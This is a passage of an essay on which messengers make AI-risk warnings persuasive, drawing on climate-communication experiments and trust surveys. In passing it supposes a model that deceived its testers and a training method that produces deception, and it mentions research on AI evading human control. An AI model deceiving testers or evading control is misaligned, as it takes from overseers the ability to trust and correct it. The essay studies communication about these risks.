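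Participants would also say whether they saw the author as one of them, and rate the author's knowledge, honesty and bias. *Test of vaccine endorsement by political in versus out group sources* treats these three as separate parts of credibility and notes that earlier researchers had not established which ones a shared party affects. The author who tests models would be the hardest to present as an outsider. Many researchers might see anyone who does that work as a colleague, because knowing machine learning is part of what makes someone an insider.

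Earlier experiments also had simple problems with how they labelled the writers of their texts. Case and colleagues left "Dr." in front of the non-expert's name in two of their four texts, and had to drop both texts from the comparison. Seyranian, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing climate change communication*, attributed a text to a Republican or a Democrat, but only 55% of readers in the Republican condition and 63% in the Democratic one could correctly name the party afterwards. An AI experiment should show the author's affiliation on every page.

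### How many people it would take

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. An estimate is significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary by chance around the true effect, so for 80% of them to pass that line, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 from zero.

With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their means is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors gives *n* = 2 × 2.8²/*d*², or about 15.7/*d*². Detecting an insider advantage of 0.2 therefore takes 392 people per group, and detecting one of 0.1 takes 1,568.

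Testing whether the insider's advantage depends on expertise takes far more people than measuring the average advantage. The test estimates an interaction, which is the insider's advantage among experts minus the insider's advantage among non-experts. Each of these comes from only half of the participants, and the difference carries the error of both, so the interaction has twice the standard error of the average advantage. If the interaction is also half as large as the average advantage, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so the experiment needs 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the interaction equally reliably. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains this reasoning and stresses that "half as large" is an assumption.

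| Insider's advantage among experts | Insider's advantage among non-experts | Average advantage | Interaction | People needed in total to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12,544 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3,136 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 784 |

If identity matters only when the source is an expert, as Rascle and colleagues believe, 784 people would be enough to detect the interaction between identity and expertise. If identity matters for all sources but somewhat more for experts, 784 people would give about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the statistically significant estimates would average more than three times the true size. Underpowered tests are common. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* estimated that 159 psychology studies had a median power of 18% to detect a typical interaction.

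Asking for participants' opinions before they read anything reduces these sample sizes, because much of the variation in their later answers comes from opinions they already held. In Seyranian and colleagues' study, attitudes before and after reading correlated at 0.75. At that correlation, adjusting for the earlier answers would cut the required sample by 56%, to 172 per group for an advantage of 0.2 and to 5,488 in total for the interaction of 0.1. A survey is unlikely to recruit 5,488 machine learning researchers, so a realistic experiment would compare an insider and an outsider whom researchers regard as equally expert, and report the interaction as uncertain. If 30% of participants did not return after a month, the experiment would need to start with about 246 per group to finish with 172.

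### Is it reasonable to give insiders more weight?

Suppose such an experiment found that machine learning researchers trust a colleague more than an equally expert outsider. They might have good reasons, such as sharing the colleague's values. Shared values are relevant to how much risk is acceptable, but not to whether a training method produces deception. Participants in Marks and colleagues' study gave up accuracy by consulting people who merely shared their politics.

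Insiders often do know more. Simmonds and colleagues follow the philosopher Alvin Goldman in defining an expert as someone with more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people. But the expertise has to match the question. Someone who designs car engines knows a lot about cars, but a city trying to predict road deaths would ask someone who studies accidents. Similarly, machine learning researchers know how models learn, but the danger also depends on how people would use the models and whether anyone could stop them in time.

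Insiders also have a stake in their field. This can make their warnings stronger evidence, as the example of the engineer and the campaigner showed, but it makes their reassurances weaker evidence. Audiences do take interests into account. Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, found in three survey experiments that people followed their own party less when they learned that lobbyists or donors had influenced its position. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports less consistent results for scientific disputes. In all of its three samples, a critic without relevant expertise did less damage to people's trust in a scientist than one with it, but the critic's vested interest mattered mainly to the students.

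Outsiders can be useful because they do not share the insiders' assumptions. Suppose 100 researchers estimate a risk, and half of the variance in each one's error comes from assumptions they all share. Their average is then only about as accurate as the average of two people whose errors are independent, and asking a 101st researcher would barely help. Adding an outsider whose errors are independent but typically twice as large would reduce the error by about 6%, if the outsider's estimate got 11% of the weight and each insider's less than 1%. The same applies to rationalists, since a hundred people who formed their views from the same essays provide only as much information as a few independent opinions.

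Seyranian and colleagues found some sign that people look to outsiders on factual questions. Participants' attitudes to climate change shifted more after they read a text from their own party, but their judgments of whether the scientific claims were plausible shifted more after a text from the other party. The Republican groups were small, with only 17 or 18 people reading the Democrat's text and 24 reading the Republican's.

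A community's unanimity can also mislead. Suppose 10,000 people read an argument that AI will end in catastrophe, and the 300 it convinces form a community. Everyone in the community is worried, but that would also be true if the argument had convinced 6,000. A listener learns more from the share of readers the argument convinced than from agreement among the community's members.

Machine learning has a similar problem in reverse, because people who think the work is too dangerous may avoid the field or leave it, as Jacob Coxon did. The researchers who stay will therefore seem less worried, as a group, than all the people who have considered the question.

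### Judging the argument and ignoring the speaker

One could avoid these problems by judging arguments regardless of who makes them. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on the speaker, and a listener who rejects a sound argument because a rationalist made it has made a mistake.

People can tell shared identity apart from expertise to some extent. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues. The arguments persuaded Americans just as well when they knew that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that information about a policy weakened the influence of party endorsements, but thinking harder did not do so by itself. In *Do Populists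 Listen to Expertise?*, a study of more than 7,500 people in five countries, stronger arguments for expert advice had a similar effect on populists and non-populists, although populists were less willing to accept the advice overall. However, Esposo and colleagues found that better arguments did not help outsiders who criticised a group.

Listeners who cannot check an argument have a harder task. Güngör and colleagues observe that knowing almost anything interesting about the world means relying on other people. A layperson can follow the reasoning from "this model deceived its testers" to "we should not release it", but has to take someone's word that the model did so. A layperson's failure to find a flaw in a technical argument is also weak evidence that the argument is sound, since someone who can't play chess wouldn't find the flaw in a losing plan either. And a speaker who wants to win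 may leave out the best opposing evidence, so the speaker's honesty and interests matter even when every sentence is true.

Machine learning researchers can run many of the tests themselves, so they have less excuse than the public for accepting or dismissing a claim because of its source. Laypeople can still ask who has checked the claim. A rationalist group's report of AI deception should carry more weight once researchers who expected the opposite have repeated the test and gotten the same result.

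## What climate communication found with messengers matched to their audience

As with AI, scientists have warned the public about climate change, and researchers have spent years testing who can best deliver that warning. Many people resisted it partly because of their political identity, so researchers tried to reach them through speakers from their own side.

In the United States, most of the resistance comes from Republicans. In a March 2018 Gallup poll reported in the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2018), 35% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats thought human activity causes global warming. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, the Republican congressman John Curtis compared many conservatives' reaction to the subject with how Democrats feel about Donald Trump's border wall.

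A retired general who warns conservatives about climate change shares an identity with many of them. He also surprises them, because they expect such warnings from the left, and he may talk about flooded military bases while a scientist would talk about carbon dioxide. If he changes their minds, the reason could be the shared identity, the surprise or what he said.

### Republicans who contradicted a Republican

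Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs, the political scientists who wrote the Monkey Cage article, tested corrections with almost the same content from different messengers. They recruited 1,338 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read an article in which the Republican senator James Inhofe said that climate science was unsettled. Some read nothing else, and the rest also read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. Each correction cited the same international report and ended with the same quotation urging people to defer to the experts.

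Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the correction when it came from Republican politicians. The largest difference was in how serious they rated climate change, which was up to 15% higher than when scientists made the correction. Democrats also agreed with climate science more after a Republican's correction than after a Democrat's.

Shared identity cannot explain the Democrats' response, because a Republican politician is an outsider to them. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs suggest that a Republican's statement accepting climate science is more credible to everyone because it is surprising and the speaker has something to lose. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his seat in a 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change. For Republican readers, both surprise and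 shared identity could have made the Republican politicians more persuasive, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

The evidence about Republicans is also limited, because they made up only about a fifth of the sample, or fewer than 70 people for each version of the article. In a pilot with 970 people, Republicans rated their belief that climate change exists at 7.6 out of 10 after a Republican's correction and 7.2 after a scientific one. With 64 and 46 people in those groups, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Democrats in the pilot were slightly less convinced that humans cause climate change after a Republican's correction than after the denial alone (7.97 against 8.36). But the pilot worded the correction differently for each source, so Benegal and Scruggs ran the larger experiment.

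### The same appeal under five labels

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, compared a wider range of messengers using identical wording. They showed 1,850 Mechanical Turk workers an appeal for renewable energy that presented climate change as a threat to either the environment or national security. They attributed the appeal to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders, climate scientists or unnamed "groups".

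Messages from military leaders made people more likely to see climate change as a national security threat, whichever version they read. The effect appeared among Democrats as well as Republicans, so it did not depend on conservatives seeing the messenger as a member of their own group. But support for renewable energy laws did not rise when military leaders made the national security appeal.

Bolsen and colleagues predicted that climate scientists would strengthen the environmental appeal, where their expertise was relevant, but in the full sample they did not. When scientists made the national security appeal, readers were less convinced that climate change was happening than when the source was unnamed. Readers may have thought it was not scientists' place to comment on national security.

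The table shows how much each named source changed Republicans' answers to the environmental appeal, compared with the unnamed groups.

| Source | Climate change threatens the environment (1–5) | Support for renewable energy laws (1–7) | Scientists agree that humans are the cause (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican leaders | +0.50 | +0.51 | +0.60 |
| Climate scientists | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
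| Military leaders | +0.17 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Democratic leaders | −0.10 | +0.07 | +0.04 |

Republican leaders had the largest effect on all three questions. But climate scientists did nearly as well at convincing Republicans that scientists agree, which is a question about the scientists themselves. The party leaders' advantage was larger on how threatening climate change seemed and what the government should do about it.

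These differences are uncertain because only about 55 Republicans read each version. Bolsen and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which require weaker evidence than the usual two-tailed ones, and marked results as significant at the 10% level. With seven questions, four named sources and two appeals, they made 56 comparisons among Republicans. Judging by their coefficients and standard errors, only two of these would pass a two-tailed test at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. In one, Republican leaders who made the national security appeal reduced the belief that politics drives climate research by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale. In the other, military leaders made climate change seem more of a threat to national security.

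### Trusted speakers with no rival messenger

The studies that found the largest changes did not compare the matched speaker with anyone else. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University and an evangelical Christian, often speaks to evangelical audiences. Most American evangelicals reject the idea that humans cause climate change.

*Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (Webb and Hayhoe, 2017) tested one of Hayhoe's lectures on students at Houghton College, an evangelical college in New York State. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, 63% of the participants were evangelicals and about half were conservatives and Republicans. Students became more convinced of climate change by about the same amount whether they heard the lecture live or watched a recording.

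Together with Mark Bloom and Brian Webb, her father, Doug Hayhoe, then showed the recording to students at three evangelical colleges in New York State, Texas and Canada (*Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change*, 2019). At Dallas Baptist University, whose students were the most conservative, the share who thought global warming was happening rose from 51% to 87% (Physics World, *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate*, 2019).

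Neither study had a comparison group that heard no lecture or one that heard it from someone who was not an evangelical. Students who answer the same questions just before and just after a lecture at their own college can guess which answers should change. The results suggest that an evangelical scientist can reach evangelical students, but they don't show that she does so better than another scientist would.

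The Journalist's Resource describes a field experiment, published in 2021 by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues, that did have a control group. The researchers randomly assigned zip codes in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, to receive online video advertisements or none. The speakers were Katharine Hayhoe, Bob Inglis, the retired Air Force general Ron Keys and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a centrist think tank. The advertisements ran for a month in the summer of 2019, and people in the targeted areas received about seven videos each. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, 540 of them Republicans.

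In the targeted areas, 40% of Republicans said global warming was real, compared with 33% elsewhere. The share who thought humans caused it was 29%, compared with 19%, and the share who expected it to harm future generations was 41%, compared with 25%. If the Republicans were split evenly between the two kinds of area, the 95% interval would be about −1 to 15 percentage points for the first difference and about 8 to 24 for the third. Because neighbours tend to resemble each other, the true intervals are probably wider.

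Democrats' views shifted too. In the targeted areas, 85% of them thought humans caused global warming, compared with 76% elsewhere, almost as large a difference as among Republicans. Goldberg and colleagues attribute the overall results mainly to Republicans, but the Democrats' answers suggest that the videos' effect did not depend only on shared identity.

Nobody saw a liberal speaker deliver the same scripts, and each speaker gave a different message. Keys, for example, talked about rising seas at military bases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a campaign can work outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show whether a campaign should spend its money on a speaker like Keys or on a better script.

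### What the content adds

The Hayhoe studies give some evidence on whether the lecture's religious content mattered. Some students watched a shorter version without the Christian framework, and their opinions changed as much as those of students who saw the full lecture, except on a question about Christian responsibility. Doug Hayhoe suggests that an invitation from an evangelical college may act as an endorsement, so an equally gifted scientist who was not an evangelical might do as well there. If he is right, the audience's trust in the host matters more than the speaker's membership in the group.

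Two "megastudies" compared many messages at once in large experiments. One of them, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects were similar in both parties, although theories of targeted messaging predict differences. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, telling people that scientists agree had the strongest effect on their belief that the world has warmed.

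The other megastudy, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 ways of getting people to take public, political or financial action on climate change. One told participants that legislators from both parties and nonpartisan scientists had backed the same law. The most consistently effective message was a different one, which told people that collective action had worked before and would make them feel good and connected, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Another message, about the purity and sanctity of American land, motivated Republicans to take financial action such as donating. It appealed to values that conservatives tend to hold, without needing a conservative to deliver it.

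In contrast, the speaker's party clearly mattered in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, a survey experiment on the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The information came from a researcher or a podcaster, who was either a Republican or a Democrat. Republicans supported geoengineering 10% more when a fellow Republican described it than when a Democrat did, and trusted the speaker 34% more. For Democrats, the figures were 7% and 28%. Shared party therefore affected trust three to four times as much as it affected support. Whether the speaker was a researcher or a podcaster made little difference.

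*Six minutes to promote change* (Sauer, Capps and colleagues, 2021) found that the most effective messenger depended on the outcome measured. In the experiment, 184 students at a university in the south-eastern United States each watched one of three six-minute videos, assigned at random: a lively science lecture, an explanation that 97% of climate scientists agree, or a video of conservative politicians, military leaders, religious figures and celebrities. The video about scientific agreement raised acceptance of the consensus and the sense of risk the most. The video of conservative and other prominent figures increased support for action more than the lecture did, mainly among conservatives. Only 19 conservative students saw it, and most conservatives in the class already accepted that humans affect the climate.

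Scientists can also reach people who distrust them. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told people how many climate scientists agree on climate change, and this strengthened people's beliefs about it very slightly (*d* = 0.06 to 0.10). The message did not backfire among right-leaning people or those with little trust in climate scientists. Both groups changed their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, because their estimates were less accurate to begin with.

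Several other results count against matched messengers. Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) summarise their findings in their title, *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2025 experiment in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists. *Endorsements vs. information* reports COVID-19 experiments in which endorsements from partisan figures often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, while nonpartisan information from experts often increased it and rarely divided the parties.

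Few studies favour matched messengers. *Counteracting climate denial*, a systematic review, found only three that supported the use of trusted public figures, including one with evangelical students. In another, military speakers made conservatives more concerned about climate change but no more supportive of policies to limit it.

### How long the changes lasted

Most of these experiments measured opinions immediately, but Doug Hayhoe and colleagues questioned the students at Dallas Baptist again a month later. On most questions, the students were still more convinced than they had been before the lecture. The study had no control group, though, so other events during that month or answering the questions repeatedly could account for some of the change.

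Goldberg and colleagues surveyed people after a month of advertising but did not check later whether the effect lasted. Voelkel said that short messages, unlike surgery, "do not permanently fix the problem". Nobody in this research appears to have tested whether a matched messenger's influence fades more slowly than another messenger's, as Crano's theory would predict for an in-group dissenter.

### From climate to AI

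The Republican politicians in Benegal and Scruggs's experiment were persuasive partly because their party had taken the other side. Opinion about AI may not divide by party in the same way. If it does not, a Republican who warns about AI is neither surprising nor especially brave. Natalie Wyer's experiments also suggest that a shared party matters less when the parties do not disagree about the issue. A campaign about AI that followed the climate research and hired conservative speakers for conservative audiences might therefore gain very little.

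Matching messengers to audiences by party might even create the division it was meant to overcome. If people first hear about AI catastrophe from politicians, they may start to treat it as a party issue. In the COVID-19 experiments, an endorsement from Donald Trump pushed the two parties' responses apart, which gives some reason to worry about this. Military leaders and other speakers with no obvious party would carry less of this risk.

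The climate messengers also had a scientific consensus to pass on. More than 97% of climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, largely because of human activity, so a politician with no training in physics could tell people to trust the experts. Someone who says the same about AI has to say which experts, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fear a catastrophe and Yann LeCun does not. People who warn about AI therefore can't use the message that was most effective at changing beliefs about warming in Voelkel's study, except to support a narrower claim on which researchers agree.

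Disagreement may also make a message less persuasive. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* reports an experiment in which politicizing the science weakened the effect of a consensus statement on nearly all partisans. Climate scientists were almost unanimous, whereas some of the doubt about AI comes from leading researchers with serious arguments, and it is reasonable for listeners to take that doubt into account.

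Climate scientists were also warning a resistant section of the public that saw them as outsiders, whereas many warnings about AI come from outside the expert field, and part of the resistant audience is the field itself. The closest climate equivalent would be a petroleum engineer warning other petroleum engineers that their industry is dangerous. None of these experiments tested warnings on an audience of that kind.

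Democrats responded to Republican politicians, which suggests that a surprising messenger can persuade people who do not share the messenger's identity. This seems likely to carry over to warnings about AI. A machine learning researcher may persuade members of the public without being one of them, because the researcher appears to speak against the field's interests.

The megastudies also suggest that the differences between messengers might be small. Suppose a short warning about AI raised the share of people who are worried by 2 percentage points when an outsider gave it and by 3 when an insider did. If about half the audience was worried, an experiment would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one-point difference. Goldberg's field experiment found much larger changes, but it delivered about seven videos per person and compared them with no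 campaign.

Doug Hayhoe's idea about hosts would be easier to test than matching speakers by party, and may suit AI better. Researchers could show the same recorded talk by a rationalist to machine learning students in several departments, telling half of them that their own department had invited the speaker and the other half that an outside AI safety group had. If the department's invitation made the talk more persuasive, outsiders could gain some of the advantage insiders have without claiming to be insiders.

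## Who counts as an insider to each audience for AI warnings

The retired generals who spoke to conservatives about climate change would probably be less persuasive to machine learning researchers. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) asked 524 researchers how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public's interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). Those working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56 in a similar 2018 survey, one of the highest ratings for any institution.

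Nobody appears to have asked the main audiences for AI warnings which speakers they see as members of their own group. Surveys of trust are the nearest substitute, but people can trust a doctor they see as an outsider and distrust a cousin they see as one of their own.

### Academic machine learning researchers

Zhang and colleagues wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 17% replied. Respondents trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations most. Among American companies, they had relatively high trust in OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and the least in Facebook. The survey predates ChatGPT and took place only six months after OpenAI announced that it would stop being purely non-profit, so researchers may now think differently about OpenAI.

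Researchers see safety as part of their own work. In the same survey, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 49% in 2016. But the definition had changed in between, and the new one covered any work on making AI more robust, more trustworthy or better at doing what its operator intends, such as making a warehouse robot drop fewer boxes. Respondents also gave less importance than the public did to "value alignment", meaning that AI systems are safe and fit human values. A researcher who warns that systems fail in unexpected ways is therefore describing a problem colleagues already see as theirs, while one who warns of extinction may sound like an outsider.

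### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

Even AI researchers can sound like outsiders, depending on who reports their views. In January 2024, the research group AI Impacts released a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspected a slant because AI Impacts had received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support effective altruist causes. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism, said that more and more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the industry's agenda.

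Other critics objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply.

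Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, answered that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers worry about extinction. Her team had invited more people, from more conferences, after earlier complaints that too few had replied. She said the criticism that they were effective altruists was probably hard to prevent, though she supposed she could denounce the movement. She thought she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and said her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed.

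A sponsor could distort a survey through its wording, its choice of whom to invite or its effect on who replies. Readers can check the wording and the invitations whoever paid, and Dietterich's and Mitchell's complaints would be just as strong if the survey had a different sponsor. Replies are harder to assess. About 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, and the half who gave a figure of at least 5% were only 7% of those invited. If worried researchers were keener to reply, or if people who disliked the sponsor stayed away, the survey overstated the field's worry.

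Funding alone is weak evidence of a slant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a shorter version of their paper that Open Philanthropy also supported their 2019 survey, whose respondents were less concerned than the public about value alignment. But the sponsor may still affect how persuasive a survey is. Doug Hayhoe suggested that an invitation from an evangelical college lends a speaker some of the college's standing. AI Impacts seems to have lowered its survey's standing with some readers, who could dismiss the answers of 2,778 colleagues as an effective altruist project.

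### Employees of AI companies

Staff at the leading AI companies often have effective altruists as colleagues. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many effective altruists have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could bring great benefits or great harm. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. An Anthropic engineer may therefore hear a warning from an effective altruist on the same team, while a university researcher may know the movement mainly from the news.

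No public survey appears to measure whom these employees trust, and the nearest polls cover wider groups. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. But 51% of those who had worked in the industry were unconcerned, compared with 45% overall, so they were more likely to have an opinion but not clearly more worried.

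The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, commissioned *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group listed. Heavily regulated development was even more popular with these workers, so some must have supported both. The poll probably included few of them, and nothing indicates how many worked at a leading laboratory.

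Company loyalty can also turn a worried employee into an outsider. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. An OpenAI researcher who shares the fears Mills reported from inside the laboratories might think Lehane meant people like her.

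People who leave AI companies are harder to class as insiders or outsiders. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, quit in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices. Current staff might see either man as someone who knows the work or as someone who gave up on it. Kokotajlo thinks many safety advocates are too cosy with the companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

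### The general public

To most of the public, a machine learning insider belongs to an industry they distrust. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net figures for whom Americans trust to use AI responsibly. Only people themselves (+16), family members (+7) and friends (+5) came out above zero, while AI companies stood at −14 and large technology companies at −18. Semafor reports a poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Surveys in Europe show a similar distrust of technology executives, as Lahiri (2026) reports in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*

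Someone who doubts that a chief executive will use AI well may still believe the executive's warning about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% distrusted the companies' leaders, so at least 47% both had this concern and distrusted the leaders.

University researchers start from a better position. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, AI researchers at universities were among the most widely trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, along with international bodies and AI researchers at non-profits. But one in five people trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact.

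Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. A researcher who warns about AI shares that concern, so the public may see them as less of an outsider than a researcher who offers reassurance.

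### The right and the left

Walter and colleagues found that political ideology predicted people's views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists. Clearer Thinking, a research group, found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI in American data from October 2025. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

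Liberals have, however, become more likely than conservatives to worry about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Clearer Thinking measured concern about AI in general, so the results need not conflict. If the gap lasts, a warning of catastrophe will increasingly sound like something the left believes.

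Conservatives also seem harder to reach through any messenger. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 29% of conservatives and 31% of Republican women trusted nobody on AI safety. In focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

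Some writers on the left distrust the same executives because of their wealth. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic are spending their investors' money.

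Effective altruists can be outsiders to both sides. They are suspect to conservatives because most lean left (about 70% in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites), and to people like Lennard because their movement is popular in Silicon Valley and has rich technology donors.

### Legislators

No published survey seems to show whose warnings about AI legislators trust. Legislators belong to the same parties as voters, but their votes are public, and Dominic Abrams found that people follow their own group more in public. A Republican senator might find an outsider's warning convincing and still vote with a party whose president calls the danger a hoax.

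A few legislators have publicly chosen their allies. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, appeared with Ladish in a viral video about superhuman AI. Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money has polarised the field and policymakers now either embrace AI safety or resist it.

Some of that money pays for super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Those backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump accuse "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. A legislator who believes this will see any Anthropic researcher as a lobbyist, whatever the researcher has published. The accusation is harder to make against a professor like Yoshua Bengio, who has no AI company to protect.

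### How labels move a speaker outside the group

The word "doomer" has spread from disputes among researchers to national politics. Dietterich used it to describe survey questions. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, now calls groups with ties to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In September 2026, after Altman and Amodei had called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The slogan contrasts the movement with the nation, so a speaker's standing in machine learning is irrelevant to it.

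Publishing in the field gives little protection against being associated with effective altruism. Amodei co-authored a 2016 paper on AI safety that Zhang and colleagues cite as an example of researchers' concern, and Scribner notes that he has never identified as an effective altruist. Even so, Strom (2026) ties Amodei's company to a disgraced donor to the movement in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known effective altruist before his conviction for fraud.

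Critics can also change who counts as an expert. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that ignores aviation engineers and pays new graduates and bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. The real experts in this satire are people who have spent their careers preventing accidents. By that standard, an AI safety researcher with many machine learning papers is an amateur.

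"Effective altruist" names an affiliation, which can be worth knowing. If all of a group's donors expected a catastrophe, listeners have some reason to suspect that the donors picked researchers who agreed with them. But "doomer" describes only a conclusion. If deciding that AI could end in catastrophe makes a researcher a doomer, no insider can ever give that warning, because giving it makes the speaker an outsider. Butera and colleagues observed that people reclassify a dissenter as an outsider instead of being influenced, and the label "doomer" makes this automatic.

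It is unclear how well the labels work on the public. Forlini notes that fear of AI seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. One poll can't isolate the campaign's effect, since the companies' own warnings were in the news at the same time. YouGov published its comparison of liberals and conservatives in the month the campaign began, so the gap between them had probably opened earlier.

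### Effective altruists' and rationalists' own account

Members of the two communities tend to see themselves as early to AI safety. In 2000, when few machine learning researchers discussed catastrophe, Yudkowsky helped to found the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and that this created a pipeline of people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. On this account, effective altruists are insiders to AI safety because they helped to build it. Grace's survey fits this account, since in it machine learning researchers answered a question that outsiders had pressed for years.

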